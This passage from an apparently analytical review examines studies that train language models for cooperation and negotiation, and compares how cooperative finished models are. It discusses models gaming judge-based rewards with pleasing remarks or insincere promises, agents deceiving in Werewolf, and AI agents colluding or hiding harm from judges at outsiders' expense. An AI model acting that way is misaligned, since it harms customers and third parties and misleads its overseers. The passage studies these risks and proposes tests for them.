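MARSHAL, the self-play method mentioned earlier, is the exception. Yuan and colleagues trained separate versions of Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small form of Hanabi, and another version on all three. In Hanabi, both players received a point for each card they played successfully. They then tested the models in two systems where several copies answer mathematics and general knowledge questions, as a team in one and by debating in the other. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks.

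| Training game | Reward | Score in the team | Score in the debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 79.1 | 72.5 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Competitive | 80.2 | 75.0 |
| Kuhn poker | Competitive | 81.5 | 74.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | Shared | 81.5 | 73.7 |
| All three | Both | 82.2 | 76.0 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that competitive games prepare models for debate and cooperative games prepare them for teamwork. The debate scores fit this reasonably well, but the team scores do not, because poker and Hanabi produced the same average. On the Vygotskian view, competitive training should not produce equally good teammates. However, the differences are small, and one of the benchmarks has only 30 questions, so a single answer changes its score by more than three points. Answering questions correctly in a team also requires much more than social skill.

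The comparison is more direct in a larger version of Hanabi, where the model trained on Hanabi scored 33.9 on a normalised scale, against 29.8 for the tic-tac-toe model and 29.4 for the poker model. Training with a shared reward therefore gave a small advantage over competitive training in a similar game. The players were copies of each other, so these scores would not show whether they relied on a private convention. The model also never had to give up reward to help its partner.

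Other researchers use Sotopia, a simulated social world in which two characters with private goals hold a conversation. Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Sotopia-RL*, had GPT-4o read whole conversations and estimate how much each remark had contributed to the speaker's goal, to the relationship and to gaining knowledge. A reward model learned to predict these estimates, and Qwen2.5-7B then trained on

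reward = (goal + relationship + knowledge) / 3

with each part scaled to run from 0 to 1. The table shows how GPT-4o rated the results on a set of difficult scenarios.

| Reward | Goal (0 to 10) | Relationship (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 6.76 | 2.49 |
| Goal | 7.21 | 2.49 |
| Relationship | 7.24 | 3.61 |
| Goal, relationship and knowledge | 7.81 | 3.41 |

Rewarding the relationship improved the speaker's success as much as rewarding success itself did, but rewarding success alone left relationships no better than imitation training had. This suggests that a developer who wants a system to consider its partner has to include the partner in the reward.

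Human raters saw much less benefit from the combined reward. They scored goal completion at 5.80 after training on the goal alone and 5.89 after training on all three parts, a difference of 0.09, compared with 0.60 in GPT-4o's scores. Yu and colleagues found improvements with five language models as judges, so the result is not limited to GPT-4o. But language models may all give high scores to certain kinds of friendly remarks, and training on those scores would reinforce such remarks whether or not people found them helpful.

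In *One Model, All Roles* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a single model played every character in a conversation. Each character's reward was its own score from GPT-5 on seven criteria, including success at its own goal. In conversations with an untrained model, the trained model did better than the Sotopia-RL model. Its gains were especially large in seeking compromise, which the researchers measured separately and did not reward directly.

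In one conversation, a trained character wants fried chicken while a friend is trying to eat healthily. The character proposes fried chicken tonight and promises to go to a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as cooperative behaviour emerging from competing goals. But the conversation ends before tomorrow, so the character gives up nothing by promising, and the judge cannot check whether it would keep its word. As with McNally and Jackson's deceivers, a sincere offer and a convincing fake earn the same reward. The compromises are good evidence that the characters can find acceptable terms, but only weak evidence that they are willing to help.

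SocialRL is even further from a cooperative objective. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, describe the six-setting experiment mentioned earlier, in which each trained model represented a user. They regard an ordinary assistant's friendliness as a weakness in this role, because such a model may reveal its user's private information or give in at the first resistance. In price negotiations, the buyer's reward was the share of the price range that it captured, much as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. The seller got the rest, so once the two sides agreed to trade, any gain for one was a loss for the other. In scheduling, the model could choose only times when both people were free, but its reward was highest for the time its own user preferred, and the other person's preferences were the opposite.

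Training raised the average score from 0.39 to 0.62, about the same as GPT-5.1's. Practice at haggling in one online marketplace raised the score in another from 0.17 to 0.49. But practice at scheduling lowered the score in one haggling task from 0.32 to 0.17 and in job negotiations from 0.48 to 0.31. The reward for scheduling was selfish too, so these drops are not evidence that cooperative rewards harm bargaining, even though scheduling may sound like the most cooperative task.

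Hua and colleagues also taught models to infer what the other side wanted, choose an action and predict the reply, which worked better than teaching the actions alone. Success in negotiation was related to how accurately the models predicted the reply, but not to how accurately they inferred the other side's preferences. Modelling the other side thus helped, but the models were rewarded for using it to get the user a better deal.

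The main results of these four studies show better coordination or bargaining. They do not show whether a model would help a training partner when doing so would leave the model worse off, and none of the studies measures help for outsiders. The Vygotskian prediction that joint goals make an agent helpful is therefore still largely untested in language models.

### How cooperative finished models are

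Finished models differ greatly in how readily they cooperate. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models from seven developers play 38 games, against each other and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Coordination scores varied much less, from 0.62 to 0.85. This is good evidence that skill and disposition can vary separately, since models with similar coordination skill made very different choices when cooperation was risky.

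The last round of a repeated prisoner's dilemma is especially informative because nobody can punish a player who defects then. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 87% of first rounds and more than half of ninth rounds, but never in the tenth. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in almost every first round and in 57% of last rounds. Averaging all ten rounds would make these models look more alike than they are. Gemini 3 Pro seems to have cooperated only while it could expect something in return. Claude Opus 4.6 may have valued cooperation for its own sake, though Affonso notes that it may simply not have reasoned backwards from the end of the game.

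The developer was the best predictor of how much a model cooperated, and Affonso attributes the differences to training. But we can't tell from this comparison which part of training matters, because developers use different text, human feedback, safety training and reinforcement learning, and any of these could make a model more cooperative. Only the same-model comparison described earlier could isolate the effect of the training objective.

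Differences in model size add to the problem. The fall in cooperation from 50.3% to 1.5% was between the smallest models of successive OpenAI generations, but the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. All these models are also older than the current ones, and generations have differed so much that it is risky to assume their successors behave similarly.

Cooperation can also depend on how the actions are labeled. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older models play 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. When asked for an immediate answer, the three larger models cooperated in every round, even though the instructions stated that mutual defection was the equilibrium. They still did so when the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" was removed, but not when neutral labels replaced the words "Cooperate" and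 "Defect". In 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels, none of the models cooperated consistently in any of the games that were dilemmas.

The models apparently responded more to the words than to the payoffs. Reasoning step by step also made Llama-3-70B defect almost every time. In the smaller Llama-3-8B, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found a pattern of internal activity that they could strengthen or weaken to move the model's choice smoothly between defection and cooperation. This shows that the pattern can control the choice, but it doesn't show which part of training created the pattern.

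Affonso's models chose between options labelled with meaningless letters, so the word "cooperate" cannot explain the differences between the models. They might still have recognised a famous game from its payoffs. A test of whether a cooperative disposition transfers should therefore use unfamiliar situations as well as neutral words.

### Cooperation against outsiders

A more serious objection to cooperative training is that a group can cooperate at other people's expense. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two guilty suspects who both stay silent help each other escape justice. Collusion can require the same trust, communication and shared goals as honest teamwork, and a reward that counts only the group's success does not distinguish between them.

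There is evidence of this from simple systems. Affonso cites studies in which pricing algorithms learned to collude without being programmed to. Sellers that all keep prices high are cooperating with one another at their customers' expense. Other agents are designed to favor their own group. The Bayesian Reciprocator, for example, values only players that cooperate in the same way it does.

Evidence from language models is less direct. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on Werewolf, giving every member of the winning side the same basic reward. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. Surviving werewolves had backed up each other's claims and diverted suspicion from one another more often than eliminated ones (41% against 32%). Their cooperation succeeded by deceiving the villagers, but werewolves have to do this under the game's rules. The 41% and 32% figures also compare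 surviving werewolves with eliminated ones, so they do not show that training increased the behaviour.

Varying the partners in training is one possible remedy, because a secret code is less useful when new partners do not know it. But collusion does not always need a code, since two sellers can learn to keep prices high just by watching each other's prices. Skill at working with strangers might even make collusion easier. In Chirra and colleagues' experiments, the programs that worked best together across developers came from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and nobody had trained them as partners. The same ability could help two companies' pricing agents collude without exchanging a message.

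Another remedy is to include outsiders in the payoff. Suppose that two sellers can each gain 3 by keeping prices high, and that their customers then lose 8. A reward for the sellers' total profit gives them 6 for colluding. If the developer adds the customers' losses with a weight w, the reward becomes

6 − 8w

and collusion no longer pays when w is above 0.75. Counting everyone equally (w = 1) is enough here because the customers lose more than the sellers gain. If the customers lost only 6, the reward at w = 1 would be zero, and training would be indifferent between colluding and competing. A developer who wanted to prevent such transfers would have to give the customers more weight than the sellers or forbid the practice separately.

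This remedy protects only the outsiders whose losses the developer can identify and measure. If a human or automated judge estimates the harm, agents can get more reward by hiding it. A group may be better at this than a single agent because its members can support one another's accounts. A test for collusion should therefore include outsiders whose losses the training reward didn't count, and measure what happens to them directly instead of relying on the agents' reports.
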